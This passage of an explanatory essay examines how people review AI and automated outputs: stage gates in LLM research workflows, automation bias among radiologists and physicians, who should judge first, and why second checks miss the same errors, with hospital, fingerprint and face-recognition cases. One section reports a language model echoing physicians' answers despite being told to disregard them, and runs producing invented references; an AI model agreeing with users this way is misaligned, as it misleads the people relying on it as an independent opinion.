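Time was a better sign of whether programmers had resolved the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have revealed the missed defects. Programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An organisation that measures reviewers by their clicks and comments could easily overlook this work.

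Skill also seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Managers shouldn't assume that an earlier mistake will keep reviewers alert.

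No group in this study reviewed the agent's work in stages, so the study can't show that stepwise review would have caught more errors. It does show that passing a final test can be weak evidence that the work is free of errors the test doesn't cover.

### Approving a step before its results exist

Reviewers of finished research can see the result, which can bias their review because a striking result makes a weak method easier to excuse. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow in which people had to approve some decisions before anyone could see the later results.

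The workflow used a language model to produce social-science studies from four large datasets. Work stopped at three gates, where a person had to approve first the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally the decision to publish. In the comparison workflow, the same model went from one stage to the next without approval. Three experts assessed the output of 100 runs of each workflow.

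Critical failures, such as an invented reference or a question that the data couldn't answer, occurred in 16% of runs with the gates and 72% of runs without them. This difference can't be attributed to the gates alone, because the workflow with gates also used fixed, reproducible code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while the other used code that the model wrote. Zhu and colleagues did 80 more runs to separate the effects of the two changes, and the results suggest that each helped on its own.

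The gap was widest for a register of people in Qing-dynasty China, where 16% of runs with gates had critical failures, against 88% without them. This register hardly appears in the published research the authors searched. If this pattern holds elsewhere, gates are most useful for unusual material that a model has probably seen little of. But even with the gates, 35% of runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, so some runs with this flaw were evidently not counted as critical failures.

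The paper also offers a formula for dividing a reviewer's effort between a gate at one step and general oversight of the whole workflow. The share that should go to the gate is

(1/a) × ln(c × n × a / z)

where n is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates at that step, c measures how closely they cluster in quality, and a and z are the benefits of effort spent at the gate and on general oversight. The more candidates the AI produces, the more attention the gate deserves. If c × n × a is no larger than z, the formula recommends having no gate at all. This result depends on the cost functions that Zhu and colleagues assumed, and they didn't measure how much time or attention people spent at the gates. The formula is a reason to think about where attention goes, but it can't tell a hospital how many minutes a check needs.

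In a similar medical gate, a physician could confirm the patient's allergies and current medicines before the software proposes a treatment. She would check them against the letter without seeing a recommendation that might make an incomplete list seem good enough. None of these studies tested such a gate in a hospital.

### When stepwise review pays

Stepwise review is most likely to be worthwhile when someone can judge each part separately, see the evidence for it and take enough time over it. Checking the summary against the letter for allergies meets these conditions because the answer doesn't depend on the scan, the letter is enough to determine it, and the check takes a couple of minutes.

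The choice of treatment is harder to divide. Whether amoxicillin is right for this man depends on his diagnosis, his allergy, his other medicines and how ill he is, and a reviewer who approves each fact separately may never consider them together. Someone still has to judge whether the whole plan makes sense for the patient. A designer should write that question down before dividing the work and make sure someone is still responsible for answering it afterwards.

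Evidence means the source itself, such as the letter, the scan or the web page with the price. The AI's account of its steps can help a reviewer find the right passage, but the experiments that showed people such steps give little reason to accept the account as proof.

Time is probably the condition organisations will most often fail to meet. In the earlier example, properly verifying all three steps would take 32.5 units of time, so a reviewer with only 10 couldn't do it. She would probably do better to check the most dangerous point against its source and mark the rest as unchecked, so the next person doesn't mistake a quick glance for a review.

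## Who judges first, the person or the machine

Confirming a patient's allergies before the software proposes a treatment protects only one fact from the software's influence. A designer can extend this idea to a whole judgement and have the person reach it before seeing the machine's. For the radiologist and the flagging software, there are four possible orders:

- The radiologist sees the software's answer before she looks at the scan.
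- The scan and the software's answer appear together.
- The radiologist records her own answer, then sees the software's and can revise hers.
- The radiologist records her own answer, and the software's appears only if it differs.

The experiments on order below compare the third arrangement with one of the first two, always within a single step.

### How far wrong advice can sway a specialist

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The researchers had only simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

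| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures don't transfer directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. Wrong suggestions in 30% of cases would lower inexperienced radiologists' average accuracy by about 18 percentage points compared with a system that was always right. At an error rate of 5%, the loss would be about 3 points if they treated the better system the same way. They might well trust it more, and then each wrong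 suggestion would do more damage.

The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the gap between the columns includes any help the correct suggestions gave. Two smaller studies did compare readings with and without AI.

In one of them, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. They may have resisted the AI's error because they could inspect the marked spot, whereas a BI-RADS category gives a reader nothing specific to inspect. With so few readings, the result could also be due to chance.

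*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the other study, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

Even so, advice can do more good than harm. The same review covers MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. In both groups, readers correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (the specificity).

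People also defer to other people. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. The order in which colleagues give their opinions probably matters too.

### Seeing the AI's answer at once or only afterwards

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order of judgment with a working AI system and 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked scores of 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record provisional answers before revealing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

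| | AI shown with the X-ray | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| All findings judged correctly | 91% | 90% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Clear-cut findings judged correctly when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Clear-cut findings judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

(Clear-cut findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.)

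The first row is not very informative because only about 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group. The AI alone was right 94% of the time.

The triangles provide a better test. Findings that scored just above 60% had a triangle and those just below did not, although the AI's confidence in them was nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once were an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the line than one just below it. In the person-first group, the increase was 11 points. Those radiologists hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of their increase probably has another cause, perhaps that findings just above the line were easier to see. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate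 of the triangles' influence than the full 24 points.

Seeing the AI's flags first mostly influenced how radiologists reported minor findings. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it is tentative, but radiologists may well look more carefully for themselves when an animal's life is at stake.

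### Why the second opinion changed so little

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. When their provisional answer differed from the AI's, they kept their own about 95% of the time. This kept them from following some bad advice, but it also led them to reject good advice.

Fogliato and colleagues think that reopening a finished case takes effort, as returning to an interrupted task does. People also tend to defend decisions they have made. When radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer reported something the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. Some of them may have dismissed the AI's answer without considering it, but radiologists varied a lot in how often they wanted a second opinion, and a few never did.

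### Cognitive forcing and its price

Requiring people to answer before they see a machine's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes them think about a case before they can accept the advice. Other forms show the advice only on request or make the user wait for it. According to Fogliato and colleagues, such designs improved performance and reduced reliance on AI in earlier experiments, but also took more time and made people less willing to work with the system.

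Studies that required people to give their own answer before seeing the machine's advice have had mixed results. According to the same paper's account of earlier work, Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice, Green and Chen found only a marginal gain in accuracy, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues detected no difference. The participants in those studies were laypeople, who may treat advice differently than specialists do.

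Judging first did not measurably slow the veterinary radiologists, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual averages ranged from little more than a minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference. Judging first more clearly reduced acceptance of the AI. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI had made them faster, the person-first group gave an average of 2.5 and the other group 4.2.

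Whether forcing an answer improves accuracy depends on how often the machine is wrong. Let e be the share of cases in which it is wrong, g the accuracy gained on those cases by having the person answer first, and l the accuracy lost on all the others. Forcing pays if

e × g > (1 − e) × l

For the clear-cut findings in the table, g is 4 points and l is 2, so the AI would have to be wrong in more than a third of cases. This is only an illustration, because the uncertainty in these figures is about as large as the differences. But a hospital doesn't have to count all errors equally. If one error that forcing prevents did as much harm as ten that it causes, the threshold would fall to one case in 21.

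### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

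The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those with flawed recommendations were also 18.3 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first (10.0 to 26.6). Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss was therefore probably larger than average among those who read the wrong advice.

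The trial doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. Like the mammography experiment, it had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice only with good advice. The model's age matters less than usual because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but physicians could be just as likely to accept the ones it made.

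*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning with 72 physicians trained to use AI. The researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, both derived from three other language models. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

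That is a useful gain, but its cause is unclear. The traffic light may have prompted physicians to think harder about doubtful advice, or they may have just followed the light. If they just followed it, a wrong green light could mislead them as easily as wrong advice does.

Explanations seem to be a less promising safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that an explanation computed after a prediction can increase trust without helping a clinician tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, fact-checkers in He and colleagues' study accepted more bad advice when they could see the AI's intermediate answers.

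### Consulting a language model before or after

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, physicians could read the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, they answered first using ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare its diagnoses with the physician's and comment on each.

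| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Person first, after revision | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The two orders differed by 3.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial does not show which is better overall. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

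GPT-4 did well on these cases, so physicians who stayed close to its answers were likely to gain. The AI-first lead is therefore not evidence that this order is safer. This trial included no deliberate errors, and the trial in Pakistan didn't vary the order, so neither can show whether writing down a diagnosis first protects a physician from a language model's mistakes. The closest evidence is the four-point difference among the veterinary radiologists.

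The physicians who answered first were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists. Out of about 146 cases, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 and fell in 12. This may be because the AI commented on the physicians' own answers, while the radiologists saw only scores and triangles.

Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 43 physicians in the person-first group did not always follow the procedure, and some of them pasted in the case without their own answers. Without those six, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. A hospital that wants people to answer first should probably build the requirement into the software, because busy people will otherwise skip it.

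### Keeping the machine's opinion independent

Having the person judge first has another weakness when the machine is a language model, because the person's answer may influence the model's. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases in which the physician answered first and 29 in which the AI did. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 14 of the physician-first cases, but in only one of the AI-first cases. The model seems to have drawn on the physician's answers even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on answers that people rate highly.

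If the software receives the physician's answer before producing its own, it may repeat the physician's mistake as a second opinion. A fairly simple remedy is for the software to produce and store its answer first, and reveal it only after the physician has answered. Neither opinion then influences the other, although both may still rest on the same incomplete summary.

### Showing advice only when the answers differ

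Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could review only the findings on which they and the AI disagree, but they didn't test this. Their results give some idea of how often such disagreements would occur. The person-first group's final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, so the AI's answer would stay hidden for about nine findings in ten. With 33 findings per X-ray, the average image would still have three or four differences. Radiologists would soon tire of reviewing them unless the system showed only the dangerous ones.

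This order can't catch an error that the person and the machine share. If both miss a tumour, the screen stays blank, and the radiologist may take that as confirmation. Screening readers overlooked more cancers when the AI hadn't marked them, which suggests that this risk is real. A crashed program also leaves the screen blank, so the display should at least confirm that the software ran.

They also suggest asking for a written reason when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding. This would make it harder to dismiss the AI's answer without thinking, and it would add work only when the disagreement matters.

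### When human revision makes the result worse

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to question whether the person should always make the final decision, as they have so far. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the physicians who had access to it gained little.

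Later models have also done well on their own. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

Suppose a machine is right in 92 cases out of 100 and a reviewer can overturn any of its answers. If she corrects half of its eight errors, she adds four right answers. But if she also overturns more than four of the 92 correct answers, the result is worse than the machine's alone. A reviewer can therefore be quite good at spotting errors and still lower overall accuracy.

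There are reasons to be cautious about letting the machine make the final decision. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues came much closer to the AI's score than those in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases. The design of the collaboration may explain this, but the physicians also had more experience with AI, with only 8% using it for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Written cases also supply the relevant facts, which someone in a hospital has to gather first.

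A tool that is accurate in one test may not be accurate at another hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

If a hospital has confirmed on its own patients that the machine is clearly better than the reviewer, it should change the reviewer's task. Having her judge the whole case again is likely to do harm. She can instead look for facts the machine didn't have, such as an allergy the patient mentions, and overrule the machine when she finds one.

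### Choosing an order

In the hospital example, changing who judges first at the last step would not have been enough to protect the man from the amoxicillin. Suppose a second program recommends treatments, and the hospital hides its recommendation until the physician has chosen a drug. If both work from the summary, they will probably both choose amoxicillin, and their agreement will look reassuring. Having the physician judge first helps only if she starts from the letter or the patient instead of the summary.

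Timing matters even more when someone is still collecting the evidence than when the evidence is fixed, as with a scan. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestions appeared while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. An early suggestion could influence which questions a physician asks, so a wrong one might leave gaps in the record that a later reviewer can't see.

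Showing the case and the machine's advice together works best when a person can check the advice at a glance. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, also covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, software marked possible growths during the examination. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Having the person judge first is a better default when wrong advice would be dangerous and hard to recognise, particularly if the machine's error rate is still unknown.

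| Order | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine first | The person's own oversights, if the machine is usually right | Wrong advice can steer the person's search from the start |
| Both at once | Oversights that a quick look at the marked spot can confirm | People follow some wrong marks and may search less where there is no mark |
| Person first, then revision | Some wrong advice; it also leaves a record of the person's unaided opinion | People may ignore good advice and find the machine less useful; it may take longer |
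| Machine shown only if the answers differ | Needless interruptions, and errors that only the person makes | Shared errors go unnoticed, and people may read silence as approval; none of the experiments above tested it |

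## Why a second check often misses what the first missed

In 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia went into a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. That evening he was due to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, according to MDedge's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*. Instead, he swallowed 38½ tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

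A physician, a pharmacist, a dispensing robot and a nurse had all handled the order. In *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter (2015) goes through the case one participant at a time, which is the best way to understand it because at each step there was a fairly good reason to trust the previous one.

### How the order got through

Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of Wachter's book, recounts that the error began when the pharmacist asked the resident (a physician in training) to correct her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg. She typed 160, but the software kept the unit from the original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and recorded 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed. The 38½ tablets, at 160 mg each, came to 6,160 mg, which was the correct amount under the mistaken order for a boy of 38.5 kilograms.

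According to The Hospitalist, the software's built-in safeguards flagged the dose each time, and each time a person decided to keep it. Hospital software raises so many warnings that overriding them becomes routine. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. The investigators found that these prescriptions were associated with dosing errors, and that many of the overdoses reached patients.

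The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) explains that the pharmacist had to cross-check the new order. The pharmacist knew the intended dose, having just requested it, and so was best placed to catch the error. But a revised order that arrives in response to a request probably looks like a problem already solved.

The order then went to the robot. UCSF's director of pharmaceutical services had told Golden Gate Xpress, in *Pharmaceutical method utilizes robots to save lives* (2011), that a robot makes less than one error per million doses picked, while most manual systems have picking error rates of 0.5% to 1.5% and need a second check. UCSF (2011) reported no errors in the first 350,000 doses. These figures measure whether the robot fills an order as written, which it did here. The physician who blogs as Skeptical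 Scalpel (2015) points out in *The downsides of automating health care* that a person counting out the tablets would probably have questioned them. When the hospital replaced manual picking with a more accurate robot, it also lost that check.

The remaining check was the nurse, Brooke Levitt. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, the screen confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She was also working on an unfamiliar ward, and the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

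Lerner writes in *The Robot Will See You Now* that the nurse wrongly assumed the barcode system ruled out a wrong dose. The system compared the tablets with the order, so it could confirm only that the robot had filled the order correctly. It seemed to her that the physician, the pharmacist, the robot and the barcode system had all approved 38½ tablets, but neither the robot nor the barcode system had assessed the dose. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter than we are", and the robot was in fact more accurate than people at picking tablets.

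The same pattern appears in more than one hospital. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a near miss in which a physician read "U-100", the strength of an insulin product, as a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy system had no dose limits for insulin and didn't prompt a pharmacist to review the order, so a syringe with that dose reached the nurse. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a Canadian case in which someone entering an order for Dilantin, a seizure drug, typed "dil" and picked the wrong entry from the list that appeared, and the error reached the ward. In both cases, a person's mistake reached the next step as computer output, which made it look more trustworthy than it would have in handwriting.

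### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose 50 errors enter a workflow with two checks, and each check would miss 20% of them on its own. The first check lets 10 through. If the second check is independent of the first, it misses 20% of those 10, and 2 errors reach the patient. If it instead misses 60% of those 10, 6 errors reach the patient.

A hospital that tested the second check on its own might never notice that it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose the second check misses 6 of the 10 errors that got past the first check and 4 of the 40 that the first check caught. It misses 10 of 50 overall, or 20%, the same rate as an independent check that misses 2 of those 10 and 8 of those 40. To find out how much the second check adds, the hospital has to test it on the errors that the first one missed.

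When two checks each miss a share m of errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 20% of errors (m = 20%), both miss 4% of them (2 errors in 50) when the correlation is zero and 12% (6 in 50) when it is 0.5. If the hospital trains both reviewers until each misses only 10%, but the correlation stays at 0.5, both miss 5.5%, or about 2.8 errors in 50. Making the original reviewers independent would therefore let slightly fewer errors past both of them than halving their miss rates.

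Full independence is hard to achieve, however, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If 25 of the 50 errors are so obvious that no reviewer misses them, and each reviewer misses 40% of the other 25, each still misses 20% overall. Two reviewers who know nothing of each other's work will then both miss 4 errors (40% of 40% of the 25 hard ones). So separating the reviewers might reduce the number of errors they both miss from 6 to 4, but getting it down to 2 would take a second reviewer who finds different things difficult or has different evidence.

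### Less attention after a reliable first check

One reason a second check misses the same errors as the first is that people try less hard when someone else has already done the work. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether it also happens when the first checker is a robot.

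Researchers asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and the students had to move a small window over them to see any part sharply, so the researchers could record what each person looked at and for how long. About half of the students worked alone. The others received boards with red squares around the defects that a robotic arm had supposedly found, though the robot only pretended to inspect the boards. The pictures came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last.

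Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.30, so the miss rate rose from about 15% to 34%. The sample is small, and the evidence is weaker than it first appears because the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07.

The second checkers didn't seem to be slacking. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to 11. They gave similar ratings for their effort and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students who followed the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager who monitors how long reviewers spend on a case, or whether they open every page, could see a normal record from someone who is missing twice as much.

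The robot did not make detection worse overall. Students working alone found only about 80% of defects across the whole experiment. The robot marked 91 of 96, and students who checked after it found an average of 3.3 of the remaining five, so together they found about 98%, provided the students left the correct marks in place. A second checker as attentive as the students working alone would have found about one more defect, and whether that loss matters depends on what the defect does.

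The experiment also doesn't show how much of the loss is social. A student who sees 240 pictures with flawless marks has good reason to expect the next mark to be right, and might relax just as much if the marks came from software with no arm and no team. No group followed a human inspector. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second visibly reduced their effort, checking less and less often, and missed more defects than people who checked alone. By contrast, in an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people filled gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. Their performance did not differ, though people with a robot partner tended to say they had tried less.

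According to research reviewed by Cymek and colleagues, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner is good at it, and when their work duplicates their partner's. A routine second check in a hospital can easily meet all these conditions. Distance may add to the problem, since the people who handle a split decision often work on different floors and may never speak. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues in which 140 people brainstormed in 32 teams. Diffusion of responsibility, the feeling that the job belongs to the others, partly explained the effect of team size and dispersion on loafing.

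One countermeasure that follows fairly directly is to record the second checker's own catches and misses and discuss them with her, so that her contribution is visible. None of these experiments tested this with a machine as the first checker.

### Two people with the same information

The checkers so far worked one after the other, but two people working on the same task at the same time can also miss errors, even though each can correct the other on the spot. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), an aviation study, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss an event when the automated aid gave no warning of it, and as likely to follow an automated instruction that other information contradicted.

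This result is striking given the arithmetic above. If a person alone missed 40% of such events (an invented figure) and crew members' misses were independent, both would miss only 16%. A crew that does no better than one person performs as though both members missed almost all the same events, or as though the one who noticed something failed to get the other to act on it. A single experiment could fail to detect a modest benefit, but it would be much less likely to miss the large one expected if misses were independent.

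The same study found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That seems plausible, because a trained person can question a wrong instruction but has nothing to question when a warning is missing. If the finding carries over to hospitals, such training might have helped Levitt, who had a suspicious number on her screen, but it would have been less useful to the physician in the hospital example, whose screen showed no allergy.

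Sending the same information to two people can make a response less likely. In *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans in a US health system for veterans. In 92 cases, nobody had followed up the result within four weeks. The odds of no follow-up were about twice as high when the alert had gone to more than one clinician (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48).

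Each recipient probably thought the other would deal with it. But the study was observational, and results that go to two clinicians may belong to patients whose care is more complicated to begin with. Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts they had acknowledged and 9.7% of the ones they hadn't, a surprisingly small difference. Unlike a copied message, a conversation settles who will act, and the odds of a missed follow-up were far lower (odds ratio 0.12) when the radiologist also spoke to someone about the result.

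### When one conclusion becomes the next person's evidence

In these cases, the second person either relaxes or leaves the work to somebody else. But a conscientious second person can also go wrong if the first conclusion changes how she sees the evidence. Forensic science has studied this more closely than medicine has, largely because of the psychologist Itiel Dror. In *The bias snowball and the bias cascade effects* (2017), Dror, Morgan and colleagues use "bias cascade" for what happens when irrelevant information from one stage of an investigation influences the next, as when a laboratory examiner learns what the detectives believe. In a "bias snowball", the influence also grows from stage to stage, because each biased conclusion seems to be another reason to believe the next.

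An early experiment shows how strong the effect can be. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged to be a match in real casework years before. The examiners didn't know this, and a colleague told them it was a notorious pair that the FBI had wrongly declared a match. Three now said the prints didn't match, one said it was impossible to tell, and only one stood by the original judgement. Five people is a tiny sample, but the prints and examiners were the same both times, so the most obvious cause of the changes is the story the examiners had heard.

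The notorious pair came from a case that resembles the UCSF overdose. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI computer searched its database for a fingerprint from the scene and listed 20 candidates. An examiner decided that one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, was the source. A second examiner, who knew of the first's conclusion, verified the match, and a supervisor and a court-appointed defence expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to someone else.

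The computer had contributed to this by searching millions of prints. Such a search finds the most similar print even when the right person isn't in the database, so the examiners were looking at an unusually good lookalike. Experience with ordinary non-matching prints doesn't prepare examiners well for one this similar. Each later examiner saw the same lookalike and also knew that colleagues had accepted it.

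### A face-recognition match and the line-up that followed

Police in Detroit made a similar mistake with photographs. In October 2018, a security camera recorded a man stealing watches from a Shinola shop in the city. Michigan's state police ran a still from the video through face-recognition software, which returned a driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) that the document with the result carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead and no basis for an arrest.

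The detectives did look for confirmation. They showed a security contractor who worked for the shop six photos, one of Williams and five of other men, and she picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. He hadn't committed the theft, and prosecutors dropped the case.

The contractor had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the security video, so she was comparing Williams with the same images that the software had used. The software had searched for a man who looked like the one in the video, and she confirmed that Williams did. Both identifications therefore relied on the same resemblance, and if it was enough to mislead the software, it was quite likely to mislead her.

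A real eyewitness would have been a better check, because she would have had her own memory of the thief, with details that the camera had missed. But she would have been a weaker check than the detectives might have thought. The software selects for resemblance, so an innocent man it picks is much more likely to look like the thief than one suspected because of, say, a tip about stolen watches. The line-up would then test him on the same resemblance that had made him a suspect.

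Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit's police accepted rules that address this problem. They may no longer arrest someone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need other evidence that connects the person to the crime, such as his whereabouts at the time. Such evidence can contradict a match because it doesn't depend on what the person looks like.

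### Keeping the second opinion separate

The most direct remedy is blind second reading, where the second person examines the original material without knowing what the first concluded. The best evidence for it again comes from fingerprints. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the pairs from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of the pairs from the same person. Several examiners had judged each pair independently, so the researchers could work out that a blind second examination would have caught all of the false matches and most of the wrong exclusions.

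A second check would have caught all the false matches in this study, but there were only a handful. The wrong exclusions are more informative, because a fair number would have survived the check. Blinding stops one examiner from influencing another, but a smudged print can still mislead both, which is the problem of hard cases from the earlier arithmetic.

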